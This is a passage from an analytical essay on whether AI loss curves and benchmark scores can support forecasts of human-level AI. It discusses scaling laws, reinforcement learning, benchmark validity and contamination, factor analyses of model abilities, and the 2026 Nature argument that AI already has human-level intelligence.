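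So scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. Even where it does, a forecaster can't tell the success rate on the relevant steps from the average loss. AI as Normal Technology, a publication sceptical of forecasts based on scaling, similarly argued in a 2024 essay that scaling laws predict only perplexity and that no comparable regularity governs the appearance of new abilities. A measure that improves smoothly would make new abilities predictable, but such measures are hard to find for tasks that combine several skills. The essay also called perplexity "more or less irrelevant" to users, which goes too far given how closely scores followed loss in Du and colleagues' models.

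### The role of training data

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. Results look much less orderly across models trained on different text or across experiments from different laboratories.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that tested models on 46 tasks. They found that scores rose in a nearly straight line as loss fell, after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend.

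Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on a collection called RedPajama with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

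Small differences in procedure also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another project. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a reading test, one project's models had no visible trend because their losses were too similar to show one.

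The 39% therefore describes a particular set of models and tests, not the chance that lower loss will help on a new task. A sudden improvement counts as a failure of the straight-line formula even though the models did improve. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement methods could make downstream scaling laws more reliable.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such differences by changing one part of the training at a time. They plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Models trained on the same text fell along nearly the same curve, while changing the text shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved it. Changing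 the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing the model size, context length or training algorithm settings had little or none.

A model's loss on the correct answers can fall predictably without any improvement in accuracy, because the model can give the right option more probability and still prefer a wrong one. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other tests.

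This helps reconcile the results. Models trained on the same text seem to reach a given average loss with roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, so the model with the lower loss will usually be more capable. Models trained on different text can reach the same average with different strengths, like the two models adding numbers. But even when the training data is the same, scores don't always improve linearly as loss falls. They can stay at chance for a long time and then climb, as they did for Du and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues would count that as irregular.

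Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. Based on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, they assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They use this assumption to plan cheap experiments on small models.

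New evidence from chess supports the link between lower loss and better task performance. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. For a given amount of compute, the model size with the lowest loss on unseen games was close to the best size for solving chess puzzles. Chess is a favourable case, because predicting a strong player's move and finding the best move in a puzzle are similar tasks.

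Lower loss does not always bring better performance on tasks, even when the training data is fixed. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then adapted them to 36 tasks that involve predicting a molecule's properties. Larger models generally did better. But when Sagawa and Kojima trained the same model for longer on the same data, loss continued to fall while performance on the tasks peaked before the model had read all the data once. When they trained only a simple final layer for each task, performance tended to get worse as loss improved on 26 of the 36 tasks. The models had at most about 200 million parameters, and molecules are a much narrower subject than human writing, but the result still shows that a model can keep improving at prediction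 after it has stopped learning anything useful for a task.

A forecaster looking several years ahead can't assume the training data will stay the same, because developers keep changing it. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same architecture and sources of text, changing only how much came from each source. At equal compute, the two series had different scores on BBH and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. If developers add more mathematics or code, scores on reasoning tests could rise faster than a formula fitted to the loss and scores of today's models would predict.

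### Progress that pretraining loss doesn't measure

Since late 2024, developers have gotten much of their progress from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, neither of which lowers the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks its answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

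Reinforcement learning can be viewed as a kind of text prediction. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that one common form of it is equivalent to training a model to predict its own correct answers. This training also reduces a loss, but the text comes from the model rather than from people, and it changes as the model improves. The loss therefore can't be plotted on the same curve as pretraining loss.

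Their experiments show how much performance can change without any change in pretraining loss. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, then tested it on logic puzzles about which person lives on which floor. It solved none. After training on 510 million tokens of worked solutions twice, it solved 1.86% of the test puzzles, many of which combined reasoning patterns in ways the solutions had not shown. After 6,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 512 attempts at puzzles, it solved 24.54%.

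Using more computation to answer can raise a model's score without changing the model. Before reinforcement learning, the model had a 1.86% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt and a 12.77% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen. After reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one success in sixteen was 73.51%. The sixteen-attempt figures are useful only when someone can tell which attempt is right, for example by running a program or checking a formal proof.

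A model's loss can improve while its reasoning gets worse. Song and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. In all eight configurations, the model's final loss on held-out text was lower by 0.027 to 0.080 nats per token, but in most of the comparisons it also solved fewer puzzles. Scores on five general tests usually rose, but by less than 0.7 percentage points. The extra text seems to have helped the model retain its ability to predict ordinary writing, but weakened its reasoning somewhat.

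These were small models trained on a narrow task, and reinforcement learning on floor puzzles is bound to help most with those puzzles. The experiments don't show how well such gains transfer to other tasks.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Researchers have started to fit scaling laws to the newer methods. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 formula from Khatri and colleagues, in which a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The score rises slowly, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling interests forecasters most, but developers can find it only by continuing a run until the score has nearly levelled off. Other work from 2026 extends scaling laws to generating many attempts when a model answers a question and to choosing how many attempts to make during reinforcement learning.

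Shen and colleagues connect the two stages of training in a single formula. They taught their chess models to write out possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with a reward only for an entirely correct solution. Over the range they could afford, the following formula described the results:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss of a model with N parameters trained on T tokens, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The term f(L) is the score when C equals C₀, and it rises as loss falls. The term g(N, T) is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in C, and it depends mainly on T.

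The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict scores above 100%. Shen and colleagues present it as an approximation to the early part of the S-shaped curve, before scores level off, and it worked less well when strong models had nearly mastered the easy puzzles. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, which is a reason to expect loss to become less informative about total progress.

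### Does loss still determine how good a base model is?

A defender of loss curves can reply that reinforcement learning requires a model to find a correct solution at least occasionally, because otherwise it never receives a reward. A lower pretraining loss may give a better starting point and so lead to a better final model, even if the final score also depends on later training.

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that lower loss brings better performance on tasks. After a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, their chess models ranked almost the same by pretraining loss as by puzzle score. The rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the largest amount, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Loss predicted the final scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. The researchers saw a similar pattern in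 mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model taken after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training.

Both experiments kept the source of the training text largely the same, so they fit the earlier finding that loss is a good guide under those conditions. They don't show that loss would correctly rank models from companies that train on different data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that changing the mixture of pretraining text changed which patterns of behaviour reinforcement learning later strengthened.

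Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of success after post-training, which depends instead on coverage, meaning how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers. Suppose a problem has one correct solution, 500 tokens long. If one model writes it once in 100 attempts, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of including a success. If another model writes it once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.002%, and reinforcement learning will almost never have anything to reward. The two models' losses on the solution differ by ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, which is about 0.018 nats per token. Averaged over a large collection of text that rarely needs the same skill, the difference would be too small to notice.

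Chen and colleagues are also able to offer a reason for optimism about pretraining, because ordinary text prediction tends to improve coverage even though it doesn't directly optimize for it. In theory, coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy. That would help explain how a small fall in loss can make a model much easier to train on hard problems, and it would also mean that developers should measure coverage directly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests doing this by giving a pretrained model many attempts at each test problem. The more problems the model solved at least once, the more it generally solved after reinforcement learning.

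Even that measure can fail. Song and colleagues prepared six versions of their puzzle model from one pretrained model by varying how they trained it on the worked solutions. The version that did best before reinforcement learning solved 2.09% of puzzles in one attempt and 15.97% in sixteen, but it finished at 12.24%, the lowest final score of the six. The version with the highest final score, 24.54%, had started slightly lower on both measures. Final scores therefore differed by a factor of two with no difference in pretraining loss. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a related problem. When developers first trained a model on solved examples, repeating those examples more often could raise the score before reinforcement learning but leave less room for improvement, and sometimes the final score was lower.

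How much the base model limits final performance depends partly on what reinforcement learning does. *Primitives and Paths* describes the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. One piece of evidence is that a pretrained model often catches up with its reinforcement-trained successor when both have many attempts. If this training did nothing more, pretraining would set the limit, and forecasters would have good reason to keep watching it.

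Studies disagree on how much reinforcement learning helps when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In larger chess models, it improved the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle within sixteen attempts. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it also raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, along with some wrong moves. Song and colleagues' puzzle model, however, improved greatly even with sixteen attempts, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found gains on school mathematics problems with both one attempt and 32. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a small number of difficult problems,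 raising the success rate with 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. It added little when the model had already mastered the material, and a model also needs some initial ability before it can explore at all.

The defence is therefore partly right. A well-pretrained model is usually a better base, and within one developer's series of models the loss can indicate how much better. But the developer would also need to know the data, the intermediate training and the compute spent on reinforcement learning to forecast the final scores. AI as Normal Technology noted in 2024 that the leading developers no longer revealed even the size of their models, so outsiders can't use a formula like Shen and colleagues' and have to rely mainly on test scores.

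## What does a human-level benchmark score show about ability?

Outsiders have to rely mainly on test scores, and a claim that a model has reached "human level" on a benchmark can mean three things. The first is that the model's score equals a person's. The second is that the model has the ability in the benchmark's name, such as reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. The third is that it has this ability as generally as a person with the same score, and so would do about as well as that person on related work outside the test. A leaderboard shows only that the scores match, so it can't by itself support a forecast of AGI, which depends on the ability carrying over to other work.

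### What makes a test valid?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quality, such as reasoning or extraversion, that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from people's answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two kinds of evidence for such an inference. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities. If models' scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with their scores on a history quiz as with their scores on another mathematics benchmark, there is little reason to say that the first benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

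A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. An exam samples a small part of an ability, and examiners assume that a person who does well on that part also has the rest. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers mentally is usually good at mathematics in general, but a pocket calculator multiplies faster and can't solve a word problem.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) makes the same point about established intelligence tests. Their validity depends partly on who takes them, and many of the questions may have been in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of mathematics competitions that forbid calculators. These use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

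Two test-takers can also have the same average score but very different abilities. In the following example, a person and a model attempt tasks at five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

We could safely give the person any easy task, but the model fails two in five even of those. On the other hand, the model solves some problems that the person never could. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should therefore look at the whole curve of success against difficulty. They measure its spread,

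S² = Σ (h − h̄)² ψ(h)

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved. (They write it as an integral over a continuous scale.) Their measure of generality is 1/S, which is 0.62 for the person and 0.41 for the model. It makes sense only for comparing systems with similar averages, because success on hard tasks also widens the spread. A system that solved every task in the table would get 0.32.

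### How models passed people on GLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), introduced in 2018, averages the scores from nine tests of English. In one, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in another, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing; and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. The best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 24, 2019. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) then measured how well people did, to find out how much room for improvement remained.

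The human baseline came from hired crowdworkers, who read brief instructions for a task and practised on 20 examples. They needed 65% correct to continue, which was a low bar because they could reveal the answers as they practised. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for the smallest), and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The workers averaged 87.1. This baseline lasted about six weeks. By early July, a model had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

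Better-qualified people would have stayed ahead of the models for longer. On the grammar test, where 100 is a perfect score, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 and the leading model in May scored 65.4. Five linguistics doctoral students, whose answers were also combined by majority vote, had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. Nangia and Bowman called their own baseline conservative for this reason.

The Quora test shows how a model can beat people without being better at what the test seems to measure. Crowdworkers judged 80.4% of the question pairs correctly and BERT-Large 89.3%, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the dataset's labels, which suggests that part of the task was learning how the dataset's creators used the word "duplicate". When they trained BERT on only 500 pairs, its accuracy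 fell to 75.4%. Unlike BERT, a person who reaches 80% after 20 examples could probably learn another set of labelling rules just as quickly.

### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that leads to the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose that in most pairs where one sentence follows from another, the sentences share many words. A model could then do well by counting shared words. It would wrongly label "Ann called" as following from "Ann or Ben called", but it would lose few points if the test rarely included such pairs.

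GLUE came with a diagnostic set that made such weaknesses easier to see. Experts wrote pairs of sentences and tagged each pair with the features of language it tested. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. Wang and colleagues report that models were near or below chance on some features, including sentences with "or". Models had particular trouble with contexts that reverse the usual direction of inference. For example, owning a poodle implies owning a dog, but owning no dog implies owning no poodle. So models had passed the human baseline on GLUE's average score while still being much worse than people at telling what follows from a sentence.

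One of the nine tests, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, had been hard for models from the start. Experts had designed the original sentences to contain no statistical clues. People scored 95.9%. In May 2019, BERT and the leading model both scored 65.1%, and no system on the leaderboard had done better than always giving the more common answer. Some researchers suspected the test was broken. Within a few months, other researchers had raised the score to 90.4% by using simple rules to generate extra training examples.

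This result is evidence against the idea that such models could never solve these problems. It also makes the test less useful, because a score that rises after developers produce training examples for one kind of problem is weak evidence that the model's common sense has improved on other kinds.

### The same thing happened to SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in May 2019 as a harder replacement for GLUE. It has eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers should be able to do, and its designers expected significant progress to require substantial innovations. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed Microsoft's model DeBERTa at 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8.

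That lead is too small to mean much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that for tasks without an existing human score, SuperGLUE's creators had five workers vote on 100 randomly chosen examples. They admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in training. With 100 examples and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If all eight tasks had that standard error, the average would have a standard error of about 1 point, which is twice DeBERTa's lead.

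A larger and more careful human sample would have shown whether the scores matched, but not whether DeBERTa was as good with language as the workers. The AI Index pointed out that beating people on average doesn't mean beating them on every task. More importantly, SuperGLUE only required models to choose or locate answers. Researchers trained DeBERTa, a model of the same general type as BERT, further for each task. It couldn't have written a letter or held a conversation, which any of the workers could do.

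### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the benchmark, it will score about 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. If people score 65%, contamination alone has raised the model's score from below human level to above it.

*Measuring what Matters* argues that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Widely used questions get copied across the internet, and researchers keep the training methods that do best on a popular benchmark, which can make those methods fit the benchmark too closely. Its main example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems for schoolchildren. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, and the review concludes that contamination has probably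 contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores.

### Reworded questions

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, looked for contamination by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and making 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who understands the method should do about equally well on every version. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

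Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, and all 50 versions of a difficult question tend to be difficult. So they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and estimates whether the new versions are harder than the originals. They checked the result by drawing 2,000 random samples of the templates. Performance changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models, even before they adjusted for the number of models tested.

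Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this difference, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Next, they changed the worked examples that the models saw before each question. The results suggest that different models failed for different reasons:

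- Phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic. It seems to have understood the problems and had trouble calculating with larger numbers.
- Gemma-2b did about equally well on both versions when it first listed the known quantities and the goal. Its difficulty may have been keeping track of what each number stood for.
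- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse on the new versions only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that these models were repeating patterns from training.

The original conclusion was therefore too broad, but the other 12 models may still be affected by rewording. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly has a standard error of about 4.6 points on the 100 originals, so this test could easily miss a moderate drop. The number of models that did worse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions.

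Neither study can settle how robust today's leading models are. Długosz and colleagues tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Contamination can't explain everything current models do. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, there was no earlier proof for Claude to have memorised. But success on one famous problem, with a mathematician guiding the search, doesn't show how often a model gets an ordinary problem wrong when someone rewords it.

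### When a test hides an ability

A score can also understate a model's ability. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples for Meta-Llama-3-8B, its accuracy fell sharply and it often gave no answer. It had solved many of the same problems with the original prompt, so it could do the mathematics. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving a problem. Someone who had tested it only with the new format would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

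The design of many benchmarks makes this kind of error possible. According to *Measuring what Matters*, 21% require answers in a specific format, which can be difficult in itself. About 81% use exact matching for at least part of the score, so a correct answer in unexpected wording may get no credit. The review recommends testing separately whether a model can follow the format and letting it try again after a formatting mistake. It also describes an evaluation in which the best results came from answers the model rarely gave, so one attempt per task would have missed that the model could do those tasks.

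People can have the same problem. Nangia and Bowman's workers may have done badly on the Quora questions because the instructions didn't explain the labels well. On examples where all five workers agreed, their accuracy rose from 80.4% to 89.4%, while BERT's rose only from 89.3% to 92.5%. Unanimous examples are presumably easier, but that should have helped BERT too, so the workers' much larger gain suggests that their original score understated their ability because the instructions were unclear.

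Bad formatting can lower a model's score, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless the testers have tried several prompts and checked the wrong answers. Bad formatting is unlikely to produce a high score, but leaked test questions and shortcuts can.

### How carefully do researchers design benchmarks?

For *Measuring what Matters*, the review mentioned earlier, 29 experts assessed benchmark papers from leading conferences. Only about a third of the papers gave a human baseline, so "human level" has no defined meaning for most of the benchmarks. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

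Some of the problems come from how benchmark designers define an ability and choose questions to test it. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Many abilities, such as acting as an agent, combine several skills that a single score can't separate. More than a quarter of the papers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

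The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills the test requires, such as following a format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any questions reused from older tests.
5. Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
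7. Study the errors to see whether they reflect the ability in question.
8. Give reasons for believing that the test is valid.

The review applies these recommendations to GSM8K and finds it a generally valid test of school mathematics, apart from the likely contamination. GSM8K's creators also described it as useful for studying "informal reasoning", but that claim needs more support because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A score that is good evidence of a narrow ability can therefore be poor evidence of a broader one.

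The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers independently assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The percentages are best read as rough estimates of common practice in academic research.

### Do benchmarks measure one ability or several?

A model's scores on many benchmarks might reveal something general, even though any one benchmark can mislead in these ways. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

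Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all the others, a single number per model is enough to predict most of the table. The analysis finds the smallest set of such numbers, called factors, that accounts for how the scores vary together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive. A factor summarises a pattern in the scores, which doesn't by itself show that the factor is intelligence.

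In principal component analysis, a closely related method, the strength of the general factor has a simple formula when all pairs of tests are equally correlated. With K tests and a correlation of r between each pair, the first component explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variance. For five tests with correlations of 0.5, this is 60%. With correlations of 0.875, it is 90%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. A single component explained 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. By this measure, models' abilities are more closely correlated than people's.

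Part of the explanation is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age. Krakauer subtracted the average trend over time from each benchmark, and the general component still explained 77%. So among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

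Kearns argues that the general factor is illusory and mostly reflects model size. Using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from BBH, he first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common and was moderately related to the number of parameters. He then added size to the analysis and adjusted for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%. This gave three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first involved simple tasks such as counting objects, the second included logic and sarcasm, and the third involved keeping track of several steps.

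His results don't fully support that conclusion. When he adjusted the scores without adding size, he got almost the same three factors, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment seems to have split the general factor, with little contribution from size. In a separate check, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else must also link them. His method predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

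Even if size explained the whole factor, the factor could still represent a real ability. Larger models may do better on many tests because size gives them skills that all the tests require. But Krakauer suggests the factor could also arise because models learn from much of the same internet text and developers try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer also believes that the general factor has begun to weaken as developers specialise. On the five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the following six months, though each group had only seven models. A second factor seemed to appear with the reasoning models released from September 2024, but that analysis covered only four models and four benchmarks, too few for a significance test.

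As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, for instance between knowledge and programming. But removing the general component itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found. The individual correlations may still be informative, since advanced mathematics and science remained positively correlated, but the average is not evidence that improving one ability harms another.

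A strong general factor would not show that models are at human level, because it describes how models differ from one another. If every model scored 20 points lower on every benchmark, the factor would be exactly as strong. It also covers only the abilities that someone has tested, so the analysis couldn't reveal that all models were equally bad at something no benchmark included.

The factor also makes it harder to tell what an individual benchmark measures. If scores on one mathematics benchmark are almost as closely related to scores on programming and general knowledge as to scores on another mathematics benchmark, they may be a good indicator of a model's overall capability but a poor one of its mathematical ability in particular. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that any hidden intelligence lies behind the scores.

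### Should theories of human ability apply to models?

Freiesleben thinks researchers should begin with a theory of how abilities are related. He recommends a nomological network, an idea from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which defines an ability partly by its expected relations to other abilities. For example, people who reason well tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence should be largely independent of reasoning. A valid reasoning test should therefore correlate with tests of working memory, but only weakly with tests of emotional intelligence.

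Freiesleben would take the first version of the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in human psychology. The theory places narrow skills, such as continuing a sequence, under broad abilities, such as reasoning, with a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow skill, combine the results into scores for the broad abilities, and check whether those scores are related as the theory predicts. If not, they would have to revise the benchmarks or the theory.

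Kearns rejects this starting point. He argues that people and language models are different cognitive systems, and that researchers should infer the structure of models' abilities from their scores. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac gives his view some support. They tried to sort benchmark tasks into broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but couldn't get an acceptable fit across 591 models. Instead, they found a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

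Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may be different, but he could reply to this evidence that existing benchmarks weren't designed to separate the abilities in the theory, so the benchmarks may be causing the poor fit. Some studies have reported models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would first suspect the tests, while on Kearns's view the result might show that the two abilities are less closely connected in models than in people.

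Freiesleben's best reason for starting with human psychology is that readers will do so anyway. When they hear that a model reasons as well as a person, they assume it also has the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning. If models are as different from people as Kearns says, that assumption will often be wrong, even when the reasoning score is accurate.

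## Do models that match people on language tests think at a human level?

Someone who hears that a model has "human-level cognition" could take this to mean any of four things:

- The model does as well as people on a wide range of tasks.
- It learns new tasks as efficiently as people do, from as little experience.
- It reaches its answers by processes similar to those in a human mind.
- It consciously understands what it reads and writes.

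A model could do the first without doing any of the rest, and a high test score is much stronger evidence for some of the four claims than for others.

### What is a test score evidence for?

A score is evidence for a claim if the model is more likely to get that score when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the score should multiply the odds of the claim. The table shows these factors for a model that matches people on a varied set of language tests. The probabilities are invented, but the order of the factors doesn't depend much on the exact values.

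| Claim | Chance of the score if true | Chance if false | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal results on a wide range of tasks | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Equally efficient learning | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Similar inner processes | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Conscious understanding | 90% | 90% | 1 |

A model without broad ability would probably fail some of the tests, unless shortcuts or leaked questions helped it. But a very inefficient learner could match people after reading enough text, and different processes can lead to the same answers. Nobody knows whether consciousness would affect a score. Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help, because it has read countless human descriptions of conscious experience. A reader commenting on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, adds that developers have trained models to say they aren't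 conscious, so their denials aren't evidence either.

Some scientists want a stricter rule because people readily see minds in things that have none. Rushing (2024) describes this rule in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. It counts behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system also has a feature that a theory connects with that ability. The rule would set every factor in the table to 1. That may be sensible for consciousness, but it goes too far for the claim about results, since doing well on many tasks is itself a kind of behaviour.

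### The case that models already qualify

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The threshold usually taken from Turing's paper is that an average judge should have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

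Models have passed this threshold easily. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that judges in a March 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The judges were choosing between a person and the model, so they were right only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result should be treated with care, because a machine can't be more human than a person, so the judges must have relied on cues that don't reliably distinguish the two. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA fooled some people in short conversations by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them.

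The best-known recent argument that AI has human-level intelligence relies on much more than this game. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system must cover a broad range of subjects, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform well in each.

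They then ask how we decide that other people are intelligent. We don't look inside their heads to verify that they understand, but infer it from what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines in the same way. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three levels:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's game.
2. Expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
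3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for general intelligence because hardly any people reach it.

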